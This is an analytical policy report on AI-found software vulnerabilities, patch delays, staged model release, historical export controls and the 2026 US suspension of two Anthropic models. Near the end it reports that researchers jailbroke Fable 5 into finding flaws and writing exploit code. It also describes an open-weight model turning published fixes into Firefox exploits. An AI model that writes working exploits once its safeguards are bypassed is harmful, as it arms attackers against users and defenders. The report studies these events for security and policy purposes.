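Finding flaws is now the quickest step in securing software. In the first month or so, Glasswing's roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Anthropic didn't publish how many of the 10,000 the partners had patched. Some partners fixed theirs quickly. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser. But Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that companies like Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products without announcing it, so outsiders can't work out what share of the flaws has been patched.

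More is known about open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. Anthropic wrote that such flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably covers only flaws already patched and so leaves out the slowest cases. Some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly.

On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 patched flaws by 2 November. A week later, the security company VulnCheck counted 217, using the ledger in which Anthropic records individual flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) called this "a staggering failure". Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, added that maintainers had received reports of another 4,866. Each of these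 figures counts something different:

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Serious flaws that Glasswing's partners had found by May | How many the partners have patched |
| 37,966 | Possible flaws that Anthropic's models had found in open-source software by November | How many are real, since outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 |
| 5,087 | Findings that Anthropic or its reviewers had reported to maintainers | How many are real, since 3,225 went out without an outside check |
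| 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers had released a patch | Whether users have installed it |
| 217 | Flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger | Patches that the ledger doesn't yet show as fixes |
| 4,866 | Reported flaws not marked as fixed in the ledger | How many have a patch anyway |

VulnCheck's 217 and 4,866 add up to 5,083, almost exactly Anthropic's total of 5,087 reports, so the disagreement is about what counts as fixed. Cornelißen explains that the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. That is 12% of the reported flaws, compared with 4% by VulnCheck's count. The higher figure is more relevant to security.

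VulnCheck also found only 15 new fixes since early September, but this figure is misleading. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported in September that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, and by the dashboard's count, maintainers patched 208 more over those two months. But they also received about 2,800 more reports. At roughly 100 patches a month, the remaining 4,458 reports would take more than three years, although some are surely false alarms and many are so recent that maintainers are still within the usual 90 days for preparing a fix.

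Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a second entry for a bug that Anthropic had already recorded. Garrity, who wrote both VulnCheck analyses, took a jump in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, but the definition doesn't support this. Garrity's earlier count of 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them is better evidence of rediscovery. Garrity also found that, for the same set of flaws, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and maintainers only 51.3%. Inflated ratings make it harder for maintainers to decide what to fix first.

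Few of these flaws have led to known attacks. VulnCheck tracked 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws that it could attribute to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two, or 0.45%. One, in the publishing platform Ghost, let a stranger read the database. With only two cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 0.1% to about 1.6%. The 0.45% figure also excludes attacks that nobody has noticed.

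### Time to deploy

Publishing a patch shows attackers where the flaw is before most users have installed the fix. Browser makers often publish the corrected source code before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. Attackers who can read a published fix don't need a model as good as the one that found the flaw, so defenders' head start on that flaw can end long before attackers have an equivalent model.

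Many users take far longer than a browser's update cycle to install patches. Infosecurity magazine reported in October that Moody's had found it typically takes three months to patch flaws that attackers are exploiting. Users have the most reason to patch those flaws quickly, so they may take even longer with others.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the head start for each group that Anthropic admitted. Suppose attackers got an equivalent model when Kimi's weights came out in early November. A company that takes a month to find flaws in its own code, half a month to patch them and three months to get the patches installed needs 4.5 months. An open-source project that takes the same time to find flaws and get patches installed, but uses the full 90 days to prepare a patch, needs 7 months.

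| Access from | Lead | Company fixing its own code | Open-source project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 7 months | 2.5 months to spare | Nothing to spare |
| 2 June | 5 months | Half a month to spare | 2 months short |
| 6 October | 1 month | 3.5 months short | 6 months short |

This may be too pessimistic for the later groups, since they could use weaker public models or OpenAI's programme while they waited, and they benefited from earlier members' repairs to shared software. It's too optimistic for anyone whose attackers got a comparable model before November. Either way, the date of admission matters a great deal, because a two-month wait uses up most of the extra time the fastest defenders had.

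### Wider access or more repairs

A short lead over open-weight models strengthens the case for admitting more defenders immediately. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models had made the dispute about restricting Mythos irrelevant. That week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had issued a call to action on AI-driven threats.

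Slow repairs, however, suggest that finding more flaws does little good. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. False reports also take time away from fixing real flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic in the autumn. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine were still undecided. Since late October, curl has required reports of low and medium severity to be made in public, because of what Stenberg called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

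Both arguments are sound, but they concern different parts of the head start. In the example at the start of this section, cutting the search from a month to a week gains about three weeks, while halving the time to fix and deploy gains two months. Wider access therefore helps most when it goes to people who can change the code themselves. In May, companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool with a public model weaker than Mythos patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributed the speed largely to the companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

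When someone else maintains the software, sending finished, tested patches would help more than sending more reports. The software company Red Hat is trying something like this on a larger scale, and *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) reported the first results in October. That month Anthropic also launched a scanner that open-source maintainers can ask it to run on their code. Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted everything. Sending unchecked reports gets information to maintainers sooner but leaves them to do the checking, which was already the slowest step.

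Competition may push developers to find flaws rather than fix them. A month after a launch, a company can announce that it has found 10,000 flaws, but repairing them takes longer and is usually left to others. If competition also leads a developer to open its model to everyone and the safeguards fail, the developer will itself have ended the defenders' head start.

### Defenders outside the programmes

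Most hospitals are unlikely to gain much from direct access to Mythos, because they don't write the software that runs their scanners and patient records and often can't change it. They depend on suppliers for patches and then have to install them, perhaps on machines they can't easily take out of use. Spare equipment would probably shorten the delay in installing patches more than access to Mythos would.

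Small open-source maintainers have the authority to fix their code but little time. Evans (2026) reports in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* that researchers are sending private vulnerability reports at record scale. A model could help maintainers sort these reports and draft patches, so access is worth more to them than to hospitals. Someone still has to review each patch and make sure it doesn't break anything. After a series of serious flaws in the programming language PHP, OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) called for sustained investment in open-source security and described the fixes as only the beginning.

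Allied governments have staff and money, but their access depends on an American company and the US government. On 2 June, Anthropic said it intended to extend Glasswing's geographical reach much further. Ten days later, the US export controls led it to withdraw its newest models from everyone. Attackers' models keep improving during such an interruption, so each week without access shortens the defenders' head start by a week. An excluded government can still install the patches that members produce for common software, but it gets much less help with systems that only it uses, such as a national tax or benefits system, because no member has a reason to examine them.

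### How to tell whether staged release reduced attacks

Defenders disclose more flaws whenever they search harder, so the number of disclosures doesn't show how long restricted access protects them. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a wave of critical disclosures in October 2026 that included flaws in PHP and in GitLab, a software development platform. Lambert took the wave as a sign that AI's cyber risks had begun to materialise. It could also mean that defenders were finding old flaws before attackers did. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to know how often attacks began before a patch was available.

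The low share of exploited flaws is just as ambiguous. Owners may have patched the flaws before attackers could use them, or attackers may never have wanted most of them. Researchers could find out by installing software as it stood in April 2026, before Glasswing's members had repaired it, and letting Kimi K3.1 Pro attack it in a sealed environment. For every flaw Kimi can exploit, they would check whether most users had a patch by November, when the weights came out. If most users had patches for 80% of these flaws, the restriction gave defenders time to fix most of what attackers could then have used, whereas a figure of 10% would mean it achieved little.

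That would measure how much protection defenders gained, but not how many attacks they avoided. To estimate the attacks avoided, researchers could compare organisations that got access in April with similar ones that got it in October. The organisations would need to be similar because Anthropic admitted the makers of the most important software first, and attackers have more reason to target them. When a programme has more suitable applicants than it can vet at once, the developer could instead admit them in random order and compare successful attacks on those admitted earlier and later. Serious attacks are rare, so this would need hundreds of organisations, and they would have to report break-ins honestly.

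Anthropic already has some of the data for the test with old software. It publishes a cryptographic hash of each open-source flaw's details before revealing them, so outsiders can later check that it hasn't changed them. Only the partners know when they released patches for the 10,000 flaws in their own products and how many customers installed each one.

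## Comparisons with other dual-use technologies

Like dual-use AI, encryption, satellite images, armed drones, synthetic DNA and hacking tools help both defenders and attackers. Governments and companies restricted these technologies before AI developers restricted theirs, also while rivals prepared to sell them. Some of the restrictions became pointless once others supplied an equivalent, some lasted for years despite rivals, and some failed because the technology was stolen.

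### The foreign availability test

American export law, which the government applied to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, has a formal test for whether a rival's product makes a control pointless. A company that wants to export a restricted item can argue that the item has "foreign availability". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets four criteria, and a claim has to meet all of them:

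- The country in question can actually get the item, by making it or buying it from another country.
- The source is outside American jurisdiction.
- The item is of comparable quality, which covers its function, performance, service life and anything else that was a reason for the control.
- There is enough of it to make the American control ineffective.

This resembles the argument from marginal risk, but the procedure is stricter than the competitor clauses in developers' safety frameworks. The exporter supplies evidence, such as catalogues, photographs or eyewitness depositions, and the Secretary of Commerce normally decides within four months. Under OpenAI's clause, the company that wants the exception also decides whether it qualifies.

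An exporter also can't use a series of small exceptions to supply everything the control is meant to deny. This rule addresses the moving baseline described earlier, where each step looks harmless compared with the one before. An item normally doesn't count as available to a friendly country if its foreign sellers need a licence from a government that cooperates with the United States on export controls. By the same logic, a rival's AI model with equally strong safeguards is not a substitute for a model without them.

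The US president can keep an export control for national security reasons even if a foreign equivalent is available, but must then negotiate with the supplying governments to end that availability. A developer that invokes a competitor clause has no duty to try to change its rival's behaviour.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese open-weight model that performed comparably to Mythos 5 in British tests, would easily meet the criteria on source and access. It can be copied without limit, so whether it meets the quantity criterion depends only on who has the hardware to run it. Whether it meets the quality criterion depends on what the control is for, because the tests covered breaking into networks but did not cover finding unknown flaws in code.

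### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks need it to move money safely, but it also hides the messages of criminals and foreign armies. The United States treated it as a munition during most of the Cold War and afterward, so each export needed its own licence. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes how this policy collapsed.

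In 1992 the US government agreed to quickly approve exports of encryption products with keys no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the work of guessing a key, so a 56-bit key is 65,536 times harder to crack than a 40-bit one. A personal computer of the time could crack a 40-bit key in about a month, but would have needed more than 5,000 years for a 56-bit key. By September 1998, when the government freed exports of 56-bit products, a purpose-built machine had already cracked a 56-bit key in under three days, and customers wanted 128 bits.

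Buyers could increasingly get strong encryption from outside the United States. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 foreign products from 35 countries, up from 656 about eighteen months earlier. At least 167 used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit standard, and on average the foreign products were as good as American ones. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group, paid for part of the survey, and a count of products doesn't measure sales. But the German company Brokat won half of the European internet banking market after offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers.

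Hoffman and colleagues also describe a 1996 government study, which found that customers couldn't judge how strong a product's encryption was and sometimes chose foreign products that only appeared stronger. A rival can therefore take a company's sales without giving an adversary anything comparable, so lost sales alone are poor evidence that a control has become pointless.

The foreign availability test could not force the government to loosen its encryption controls, because President Clinton had exempted encryption from the test in November 1996. Exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, according to his order, which is reproduced in the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). The government still loosened the controls on 14 January 2000, when the bureau's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies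 export any encryption product to non-government customers, except in embargoed countries.

Foreign competition was only one reason the United States relaxed its export controls on encryption. Diffie and Landau also point to the demand for encryption that the internet created, open-source programmers who could add encryption outside the country, a bill in Congress, a free-speech lawsuit, and the military's wish to buy commercial software with good security.

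Competition clearly did cause the next change. In June 2000 the European Union announced the end of controls on exports among its members and close partners. The United States announced similar changes on 17 July. The Bureau of Export Administration explained, when it published the new rules in October, that it wanted to ensure American companies "are not disadvantaged by such changes". This official admission, about a change announced within weeks of the EU's, is much better evidence of competitive pressure than anything public about the AI releases of 2026.

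The government kept some controls. Most products still went through a technical review, and many sales to governments outside a list of favoured countries needed a licence. In the year to September 2000, the government denied nine of 1,094 licence applications. It had largely stopped limiting the strength of products and now mainly considered who was buying them, much as AI developers do in their restricted access programmes.

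No public disaster followed the loosening of US export controls on encryption. Diffie and Landau found no evidence that encryption had played a role in the failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a senator who proposed new controls afterwards got no support. But Diffie and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in looser rules, and intelligence agencies don't disclose which communications they can no longer read. The controls had also affected American customers, who often got the weaker export version of a product because making two versions was expensive.

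Encryption is a limited parallel to AI because it mainly protects. It can hide a criminal's messages, but it can't break into a hospital's computers. It was also harder to contain than a frontier model, since an encryption program is short enough to print. MIT Press published the code of one, Pretty Good Privacy, as a book. The American government therefore gave up control of a technology that was less dangerous than an exploit-writing model and harder to contain.

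### Satellite images

American companies need a licence to photograph the Earth from space, and the licence may limit how much detail they can sell. Under a 1996 law, their images of Israel may be no more detailed than those foreign companies sell. From 1998, each pixel had to cover a square at least 2 metres wide (Brothers, 2020). The Department of Commerce's *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* (2020) lowered the minimum to 0.4 metres, which allows 25 times as many pixels for the same area.

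The department first analysed sample images and confirmed that several foreign sources sold them at that resolution. It did not allow finer images because very few foreign companies sold them and buyers couldn't get them consistently.

The same year, NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) changed the rules for all private imaging satellites. NOAA, the agency that licenses them, had proposed stricter conditions for satellites that posed more risk to national security. Companies objected that almost all of their satellites would count as high-risk. NOAA then decided to sort satellites by what was already available:

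| Who else can supply such images | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Foreign sources | Only those that the law requires |
| American companies only | The government can also order a temporary halt to some images |
| Nobody | As above, plus extra conditions for one year, normally extendable to three |

NOAA argued that it couldn't prevent harm from images that foreigners sold anyway. It estimated that there were about 29 foreign systems in 2006 and that more than 250 others had since started operating or were planned. It also thought that matching foreign companies would not be enough. American companies could not sell radar satellite images finer than 0.5 metres, while some foreign competitors sold them at 0.24. If NOAA had relaxed the limit to 0.24, American companies could at best have matched those competitors, which could then have started selling finer images.

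NOAA also suggested that strict American rules had led some companies to set up abroad, which would mean the controls had helped create the competition that undermined them. The agency had a reason to favour this explanation, since the government wanted satellite companies to base themselves in the United States.

The temporary conditions on completely new abilities are the part of this system most relevant to AI. They give the government time to adapt, for example by changing how it hides its operations, before everyone can buy the images. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that NOAA eased the conditions on the most advanced satellites in August 2023, three years after the new rules. NOAA also publishes the foreign benchmarks it uses, for example in *Remote Sensing License Tiering* (2023), so companies can see what would move them to a looser category. AI developers have not published anything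 comparable for their competitor clauses.

During the 2026 war with Iran, American companies withheld satellite images that foreign companies continued to sell. Planet Labs, whose satellites photograph most of the Earth's land once a day, began delaying images of the region in March. On 4 April it announced that it would withhold them indefinitely at the US government's request, according to Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reports that Planet Labs lifted the restrictions after nearly four months.

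CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) found no evidence that Iranian forces had used any American company's images. Iranian forces had their own satellite images, and news reports said they also got some from China. A Dubai company that worked with a Chinese satellite operator advertised images "with no export license delays", according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima. In May the United States sanctioned Chinese suppliers. The State Department's *Disrupting Iran’s Overseas Military Procurement Networks* lists The Earth Eye, a Chinese company that had provided images to Iran.

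Journalists and researchers lost more. Before the restrictions, satellite images, many from Planet, had helped them show that an American strike had probably hit a school and killed 175 people. They could still buy images elsewhere, but these may have been a better substitute for Iran than for them. An army watching a known base needs only repeated pictures of one place, but finding unreported damage requires regular pictures of the whole area. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies told CJR that a two-week delay solved the targeting problem, but was not sure that an indefinite delay did.

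The case also suggests that companies don't always loosen restrictions when their rivals have none. Planet held its images back for months while foreign competitors kept selling theirs. It had a commercial reason to agree, since defence and intelligence were the fastest-growing part of its business. If a company's most important customer wants restraint, competition for that customer can give the company a reason to maintain it.

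A satellite operator, like the developer of a hosted model, can cut off customers at once, and both markets take a lot of money to enter. The main difference is that most satellite images lose their military value quickly as troops and ships move, while a software flaw stays useful to attackers until the software's owner patches it. Even a short delay in releasing images can therefore protect people.

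### Armed drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary agreement that seven countries founded in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles able to deliver weapons of mass destruction. Its members apply a strong presumption against exporting Category I systems, which can carry 500 kg for 300 km. Large armed drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper meet this definition, although they fly slowly and return to base. For years, the United States sold armed Reapers only to a few close allies.

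China, which is not a member, sold armed drones to countries that could not get American ones, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. The Chinese drones were not always good substitutes. In 2019, Jordan put its drones up for sale, and American inspectors reported that only one of Iraq's ten or more was fully operational.

In July 2020 the United States announced that it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as if they were in the less restricted Category II of the Missile Technology Control Regime. It had asked the other members to agree to such a change, but the regime works by consensus and none was reached. American officials argued that the old interpretation gave an unfair advantage to countries outside the regime and hurt American industry. The United States remained a member and kept the written rule, but interpreted it more narrowly. An AI developer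 could likewise keep its safety framework but reinterpret a capability threshold.

The change did not win back the market. The US government approved a sale of up to 18 large drones to the United Arab Emirates that November, but the deal stalled. Meanwhile Turkey sold the Bayraktar TB2, which is too light for Category I, to more than 30 countries. Price, delivery times and political conditions probably mattered more to these buyers than the American rule did. In September 2025 the United States loosened its policy further and began to review large drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed aircraft.

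It's hard to say whether the loosening did harm. Armed drones had already reached Libya under the old policy. In January 2020, before the American change, a Chinese-made drone from a supplier outside the regime killed 26 cadets at a military academy in Tripoli. A less visible drawback is that other members saw one of the regime's founders reinterpret the rules on its own when following them became expensive.

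Unlike copies of an AI model, drones each have to be built, shipped and maintained. A supplier knows the buyer, usually a government, and can later refuse spare parts. The developer of a hosted model has similar power over its customers, but nobody has such power over people who have downloaded an open-weight model.

### DNA synthesis

Synthetic DNA companies make genetic sequences to order, usually for ordinary research, but a few sequences could help someone build a dangerous virus. A careful company compares each order with the genes of known pathogens, has a specialist examine suspicious matches and checks who the customer is. A company that skips these steps can charge less and deliver sooner, while the harm from an outbreak would fall on everyone.

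This disadvantage grows as DNA gets cheaper. Suppose the checks cost an average of $10 per order. They add 1% to the price of a $1,000 order, but if the same DNA later costs $100, they add 10%.

The gene synthesis industry came close to lowering its standards in 2009. A group of mostly German companies was drafting a code that required human experts to review suspicious matches. Two large companies, DNA2.0 in the United States and Geneart in Germany, proposed a cheaper automated comparison with a fixed list of dangerous sequences. After criticism, they and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose common standard included human review. The consortium's members have estimated that they represent about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010.

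Several things probably made the common standard easier to keep. A few companies did most of the business, and large customers such as drug companies didn't want to be associated with a careless supplier. One disaster could also have led to strict regulation of the whole industry. Almost every customer passed the checks, so they added some cost and delay but seldom made a careful company turn away business.

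However, the standard has been weaker in practice than on paper. Researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the fragments. The orders came from a genuine biosecurity organisation, which may have reassured some suppliers, so the test is better evidence of how well suppliers check sequences than of how well they check customers. In 2024 the US government moved to require federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 a new administration ordered that the policy be revised.

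A DNA synthesis company is much like the developer of a hosted AI model, because it sees every request and can refuse it. Its screening is easier in one way, because a dangerous sequence usually resembles a known pathogen, while a request to find a flaw in a program looks the same whether it comes from the maintainer or an intruder. Benchtop machines pose a problem similar to that of open-weight models, since laboratories can use them to make DNA that nobody checks unless the manufacturer has built in screening.

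### Stolen and cracked intrusion tools

The US National Security Agency (NSA) lost control of EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in how Windows computers share files, without having decided to loosen any safeguards. This was the most harmful loss of control among these cases. The NSA had reportedly kept the flaw secret for more than five years. Its rivalry with other countries' intelligence services gave it a reason not to tell Microsoft, because a patch would have ended its own access.

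A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the NSA's EternalBlue exploit. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the group published the exploit on 14 April. On 12 May, attackers whom the American and British governments later linked to North Korea used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts. On 27 June, Russian military hackers used the exploit in NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The White House estimated NotPetya's damage at $10 billion.

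Defenders had the patch 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya, but many had not installed it. NotPetya also stole passwords, which let it spread to patched computers. The attacks did far more harm to hospitals and shipping companies than to the NSA.

Cobalt Strike is a commercial tool that security teams use to imitate an intruder. Its owner, Fortra, checks customers before selling it, but criminals removed the licence protection from some copies and shared them. In April 2023, Fortra, Microsoft and a security organisation for the health industry obtained an American court order to shut down servers that ran these copies, which they linked to at least 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations. The following year, a British-led police operation had 593 more internet addresses taken offline. Fortra reported in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it observed had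 fallen by 80% in two years.

Software can sometimes be controlled even after it has been copied. Cobalt Strike needs a server that communicates with the victim's computer, and investigators can find these servers. The fall in numbers doesn't show that attacks fell as much, though, because criminals can switch to similar free tools.

Governments deliberately loosened one control on intrusion tools. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on export controls, added intrusion software to their control list. Security researchers objected that the control could stop them from reporting flaws across borders. In 2017 the members exempted such reports, along with help for victims of an attack, and kept the rest of the control. This looks like recalibration, since they relaxed only the part that had drawn objections.

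Hacking tools like the NSA's EternalBlue are the closest match to AI models with cyber abilities. The Shadow Brokers, like the outsiders who reached Claude Mythos Preview, got something that its owner had not chosen to release. Anthropic could cut off the outsiders' access, but the NSA couldn't withdraw EternalBlue. A patch permanently protects a computer against EternalBlue, while someone with a stolen copy of a capable model could use it to look for new flaws.

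### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a weaker comparison. The competitors are states that want the weapons for themselves, so they don't lose customers by refusing to sell. The hardest part of making a bomb is getting enough enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large facilities that inspectors can monitor. A stolen design doesn't provide this material. Partly for that reason, only nine countries have nuclear weapons after eight decades. The nearest equivalent in AI is the large number of advanced chips needed to train a leading model, but someone who steals the finished model can run it with far fewer. States that race for nuclear weapons also expect to be among the victims of a nuclear war, whereas most of the harm from a misused AI model would fall on people other than its developer.

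### Which controls held

| Case | Suppliers outside the control | Ease of copying | Can outsiders check compliance? | Who bears most of the harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Hundreds of products by 1999 | Very easy | Rarely, once software is online | The public, through crime and lost intelligence | The control had lost much of its effect before it ended |
| Satellite images | Dozens of countries by 2020 | Hard, as it takes satellites | Yes, by buying an image | Troops and civilians in the area | Limits became pointless where foreign images matched |
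| Armed drones | China at first | Hard | Partly, as sales are visible | People in the countries where buyers use them | Buyers went elsewhere, and loosening didn't bring them back |
| DNA synthesis | Perhaps a fifth of capacity | Hard, but easier with benchtop machines | Yes, by placing test orders | Everyone, including the suppliers | A common standard held, with gaps |
| Intrusion tools | Few for EternalBlue, many for Cobalt Strike | Very easy | Hardly, before an attack | Owners of attacked computers | Theft and cracked copies did great harm |

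Foreign supply made the limits on encryption strength and satellite image detail largely pointless. In both cases, the government kept other measures after it loosened the limit. The drone case is less clear, because the Chinese substitutes were often worse and the American policy change had little visible effect.

None of the five cases includes a deliberate loosening of controls that clearly did great harm. This is only mildly reassuring, since governments mostly loosened controls that had already stopped working, and some of the harms are secret or hard to attribute. An AI developer that loosens its safeguards because it expects a rival to catch up in six months would be acting much earlier than the US government did with encryption.

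A few companies or countries dominated both DNA synthesis and large armed drones, but only the DNA companies maintained a common standard, so the number of suppliers doesn't explain the results by itself. One difference is that the leading DNA companies all joined, while China stayed outside the missile regime. The controls also affected customers differently. DNA screening added a small cost for almost everyone and turned away very few, so customers had little reason to leave. The American drone policy turned customers away, and they went to China. An AI safeguard is therefore easier to maintain if it blocks attackers but lets nearly everyone else, including security firms, work normally.

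Ease of copying matters most after a failure. Planet could resume or stop its service at any time, and a DNA company can refuse the next order, but nobody could recall EternalBlue. Verification helps keep safeguards in place among competitors, because a company is more willing to pay for a safeguard if it can check that its rivals do too. It also reveals weak standards, as the MIT test did. But verification isn't enough without consequences. Everyone could see that China was selling drones, and this only gave the United States a reason to loosen its own policy.

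A supplier is also more likely to keep a safeguard if it would itself suffer from the harm. DNA companies could expect an outbreak to damage their whole industry, while the NSA could keep a flaw secret for years with little harm to itself. Five cases are too few to measure how much each of these features contributed, especially since DNA synthesis did fairly well on nearly all of them and intrusion tools did badly.

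Hosted AI models share most of the features that helped the DNA companies. A few developers provide the best models and can refuse individual requests, and outsiders can test them. Open-weight models are more like encryption software or EternalBlue, because anyone can copy them and their release can't be undone. A common standard among the leading developers of hosted models could therefore survive competition between them and still do little to stop an attacker who has downloaded a comparable model.

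## Agreements among developers and government control of releases

If no developer can make its rivals wait, each has a reason to release early even when all would prefer to wait. In 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, developers began to draft a common standard, and the heads of the leading companies publicly agreed that the industry should slow down. How well such measures can keep safeguards in place depends on whether they bind all the main rivals at once, whether anyone can check compliance, and whether a company or an official could use them to hurt a competitor.

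### The June order and the June directive

On 2 June 2026, a presidential executive order on advanced AI introduced a voluntary government review of new models before release. It also set up a clearinghouse where government agencies share information about software flaws. Government testers can compare several companies' unreleased models, which no developer can do alone. But taking part may delay a developer by weeks, and a developer that expects an awkward result can decline the review.

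Developers that do take part will want the review to be quick. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, as warning that any check before a release could easily be rushed. She suggested regularly assessing the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter. This would separate the check from the launch date and cover models that only a company's own staff use, such as the OpenAI prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

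Ten days after the order, the government turned to compulsion. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and the less guarded Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon reported the findings to Anthropic.

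The government heard about the jailbreak almost by accident, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials suggested that he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, and added that the cyber abilities of every leading developer's models were a concern.

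On 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the rule covered even Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the letter's requirement the first known use of export controls on a particular AI model.

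Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and that other models could do the same. It later gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Anthropic's engineers went to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that in late June the government let more than 100 American companies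 and agencies use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Correction or arbitrary intervention

The suspension arguably corrected a hasty release. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 a week after writing that it had yet to develop the safeguards for such a model, and Amazon's researchers got past the model's safeguards within about two days. On 12 June, officials could not know how much further the researchers' technique might go. They could reverse a suspension later, but they could not take back exploits that attackers had already obtained. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

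Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to major new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with the testers, and notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks.

The first argument that the suspension was arbitrary is that no published rule defined what kind of jailbreak justified removing a model. Anthropic also said it had received no detailed written explanation. The restriction on foreigners was poorly matched to the danger, since the letter would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 but stopped a Canadian engineer at Anthropic from helping to repair it. Mythos 5 also went offline, although the jailbreak concerned safeguards that its vetted users didn't have. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not written export law for models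 that people use over the internet.

Anthropic was also in conflict with the administration. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the government had labelled it a supply chain risk. This doesn't prove that officials acted out of hostility. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, after Anthropic had expanded access to its restricted model. The jailbreak may have given officials an occasion to impose controls they already wanted.

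Officials soon also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, because they thought its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's model, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Anthropic, by contrast, had lost a product that customers were already using.

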